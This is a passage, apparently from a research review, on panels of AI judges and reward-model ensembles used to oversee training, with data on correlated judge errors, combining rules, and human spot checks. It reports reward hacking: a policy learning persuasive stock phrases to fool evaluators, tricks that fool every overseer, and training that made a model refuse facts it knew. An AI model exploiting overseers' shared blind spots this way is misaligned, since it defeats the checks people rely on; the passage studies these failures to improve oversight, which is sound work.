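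Later studies measured whole panels of judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. *SynthAVE* (2026) describes a panel of 21 combinations of models and prompts that labelled products for online shops. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had judges choose the better of two responses. Their main panel used five small open-weight models with two prompts each, and they compared it with panels of leading commercial models.

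| Panel | Judges | Average error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli, seven model families | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Hossain and colleagues, small open-weight models | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Six commercial and five small models | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 |

In Kohli's experiment, all nine judges agreed on 319 of the 1,000 items, and 9.1% of those unanimous verdicts were wrong. If the judges had been independent, the figure would have been about 0.02%. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation between them from 0.39 to 0.46.

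The effective number of judges measures the judges' independence but not their accuracy. The three commercial models in the table counted as only 1.4 judges, but their majority vote was right 93.3% of the time, compared with 91.5% for the mixed panel of eleven. The three models made few mistakes, and they largely made the same ones.

An average correlation can also mislead. Hossain and colleagues simulated concentrating the mistakes in a group of judges that tended to favour an answer because of its position on the page. The correlation among the panel's votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07, so the panel looked equivalent to 6.0 independent judges instead of 3.4, but its majority verdicts became less reliable.

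### Reward-model ensembles

Research on training against several overseers began with reward models. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds. A much larger reward model stood in for people's true preferences. They compared three ways of turning five scores into one reward:

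$$R_{\text{mean}}=\frac{1}{J}\sum_j r_j,\qquad R_{\text{low}}=\min_j r_j,\qquad R_{\text{pen}}=R_{\text{mean}}-\lambda D$$

The last rule subtracts a penalty for disagreement, with weight $\lambda$. In one test, a quarter of the preference labels were deliberately wrong, and the system chose the best of up to 12,500 answers. When it chose by the mean score, quality as judged by the larger model eventually fell as the number of answers grew. Taking the lowest score or penalising disagreement prevented the fall. In reinforcement learning, these two rules also needed a small penalty for moving away from the original model. With a single reward model, preventing the decline took a penalty twenty times as heavy, which limited performance.

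Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less hopeful conclusion from human preferences. They varied the seed at an earlier stage, pretraining five language models from scratch and then turning each into a reward model. On a summarising task, a larger reward model scored the output chosen by this ensemble above the original model's in 90% of cases. The figure was 87.3% for an ensemble whose members shared their pretraining and 85.3% for a single reward model.

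However, every reward model in the panel gave high scores to some of the same bad habits. When the researchers trained an assistant to be helpful, the share of its answers written as lists rose to roughly 50%, compared with about 8% in the human preference data. Summaries doubled in length when the reward was for quality, but became shorter and left out numbers when it was for factual accuracy. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the reward models gave similar wrong scores to texts very different from anything in their training data, so comparing the scores did not reveal the errors.

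Developers have since found ways to build ensembles with less compute. *UMM-RM* (2025) mentions reward models that share most of one network, and others that developers merge by averaging their weights. Eisenstein and colleagues' results suggest a drawback, since members that share their pretraining are more likely to share errors.

Language models used as judges have the same weakness. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained a model on school mathematics by asking evaluators whether each answer was correct. When the model judged itself, its accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, but with much longer training its accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The model had learned to use phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". The researchers then averaged the verdicts of four evaluators from different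 model families, one of them the model itself. The reward became smoother, but accuracy collapsed again. The average used logarithms of probabilities, so a firm rejection by one evaluator should have lowered the reward sharply. The model apparently found wording that most of the evaluators accepted.

A small amount of outside evidence helped more than the extra evaluators did. When the model judged itself but could see the correct answers to 10% of the problems, its accuracy stayed stable. When it could see only 1% of the answers, its accuracy declined slightly. The experiment used problems with clear answers, so it does not show how much outside evidence judging an essay or a chain of thought would require.

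Another approach is to find the tricks a policy has learned and retrain the reward model to reject them. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, a 2026 paper, a policy trained against a reward model repaired this way still learned to exploit it, mostly in new ways.

### When five judges doubt the same facts

In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) show how training can enlarge an error that judges share. They trained two models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". An answer scored 1 if the judge accepted it and 0 if not, while "I don't know" scored 0.5. To discourage guessing, they made each judge strict enough to accept only 35% of the untrained model's answers.

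The judges were unsure about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. The 750 training questions included twelve about these capitals that the Llama model answered correctly, and one judge rejected eleven of those answers. After training, the model said "I don't know" for 98% of the capitals of former states that it had known before and that had not appeared in training. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", it correctly answered 94% of the questions it had refused, so it had not forgotten the capitals.

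A majority vote of five judges rejected ten or eleven of the twelve answers, and the two models trained on that vote refused to name 85% and 95% of the capitals they had known. Overall accuracy and refusal rates looked much as they would have with equally strict random rejections, so the usual measurements would not have revealed the problem.

Other errors hardly spread. Judges also rewarded particular wrong answers, which the models memorised, but the models rarely made similar mistakes on other questions. An error seems to spread when the model can recognise where it applies from either the kind of question or the form of the answer. For instance, a grader that favoured long answers led to longer answers on new questions in all eight runs. Stock phrases and calm closing paragraphs are also matters of form, so an overseer's bias towards them should spread widely.

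### The average, the lowest score or a random draw

The rule for combining scores determines which private errors a policy can exploit. In this invented example, five overseers score four texts from 0 to 10:

| Text | True quality | Scores | Average | Lowest | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain honest answer | 5 | 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5.0 | 5 | 5 |
| Trick that fools one overseer | 4 | 4, 4, 4, 4, 10 | 5.2 | 4 | 4 |
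| Better answer that one overseer misreads | 7 | 7, 7, 7, 7, 1 | 5.8 | 1 | 7 |
| Trick that fools everyone | 4 | 8, 8, 8, 8, 8 | 8.0 | 8 | 8 |

Averaging the overseers' scores ranks the trick that fools one overseer above the plain honest answer. Taking the lowest score prevents this, but lets one confused overseer veto the best text. Taking the median avoids both problems, though it would fail if three of the five overseers made the same mistake. All three rules give the highest rank to the trick that fools every overseer.

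Drawing one overseer at random for each text takes one call instead of five, but over many training steps it rewards the same tricks as averaging all five. It is a poor choice when a system must pick one text from many. If a single overseer scores them all, the search can exploit that overseer's full error, which has a variance of 1 in the earlier example, compared with 0.68 for the average of five.

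The experiments don't show that any one rule is best. Coste and colleagues got better results from the two cautious rules when labels were noisy. Eisenstein and colleagues found only small differences: the mean was usually the best or close to it, and using the lowest score was generally worse than the alternatives. In Afrin and Shihab's test with five reward models, no rule picked right answers reliably more often than the plain average, not even rules that gave correlated judges less weight. They did not test a random draw.

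Knowing which judges are more accurate does not help much either. Kohli compared the panel's accuracy with what nine independent judges of the same ability would have achieved. The best stable method closed only 11% of the gap, even when the right answers were used to set the judges' weights. *OSReward* (2026), which tests judges of agents that operate computers, reports that at least one judge in the pool almost always gave the right verdict, but that judge could not be identified from the votes. A vote among the three best judges was about one percentage point more accurate than the best judge alone and cost several times as much.

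### What a weak member costs

Suppose a developer averages the scores of a strong overseer, whose error has variance $a$, and a weaker one, whose error has variance $b$. The average is more accurate than the strong overseer alone only if

$$\frac{a+b+2\rho\sqrt{ab}}{4}<a$$

If two overseers' errors are independent, including the weaker one in a plain average helps as long as its error variance is less than three times the stronger one's. If their errors have a correlation of 0.6, the limit drops to about one and a half times. A weak overseer is therefore worth including only if its errors are unusually independent of the stronger one's.

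Several members of Kohli's panel failed this kind of test. On one set of sentences, the best judge was right 84.2% of the time and the full panel 77.7%. On another, removing Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose mistakes closely matched those of two other judges, raised the panel's accuracy by 1.3 percentage points. In the medical training by Liu, Harrington and colleagues, averaging two judges also did worse than using the better one. A developer needs some known answers to find out which judge is better.

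Weak judges can still help correct strong judges' errors. Hossain and colleagues found an average error correlation of only 0.07 between commercial models and small open-weight ones. Adding five small models to six commercial ones raised the majority vote's accuracy from 90.0% to 91.5% on one dataset and from 67.3% to 71.3% on another.

### Choosing overseers that differ

Judges from different companies don't reliably make independent errors. The three most strongly correlated pairs in Kohli's panel were all from different model families, and Claude and Gemini were the most correlated. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each family, the effective number of independent judges fell from 2.2 to 1.9, because the best judges tended to fail on the same items. But in *SynthAVE* the error correlation was 0.53 within families and 0.34 between them, so a new family added more independence than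 a new prompt did. Hossain and colleagues found a similar effect of family on one dataset but not on another.

A developer can measure how much candidate overseers' errors overlap by having them judge outputs with known answers. Kohli's estimates stabilised after about 200 items. The outputs should come from the policy in training, because optimisation changes which errors matter. Eisenstein and colleagues found that their reward models agreed less as training went on, especially those with different pretraining, so a panel's correlation on ordinary text may not hold for text that a policy has learned to write. Errors are also worth examining by type of question, since an average over all the questions could have hidden the doubt about former capitals.

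A person probably brings more independent judgment to a panel than another model would. Kohli estimated that ten people would count as 4.0 to 5.8 independent judges on the sentence tasks, about twice the figure for the nine models. The estimate is rough because Kohli drew the ten labels at random from the pooled answers of 100 people instead of tracking each person's answers, and the same pool defined the right answers. People also share biases. The human preferences in Eisenstein and colleagues' summarising data slightly favoured longer summaries, and training amplified this until the summaries were twice as long.

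People also matter for judging legibility because several language models may all be able to fill in a missing step or make sense of a vague phrase that would defeat a human reader, as the image-search system did with machine-written captions. Every model on the panel would then rate the text as clear. If the aim is text that people can follow, this is a shared error, and adding more language models would not reveal it. People are too slow to score every training example, but they could check a random sample, including texts on which all the models agree. If they checked only the disputed texts, they would find mainly private errors.
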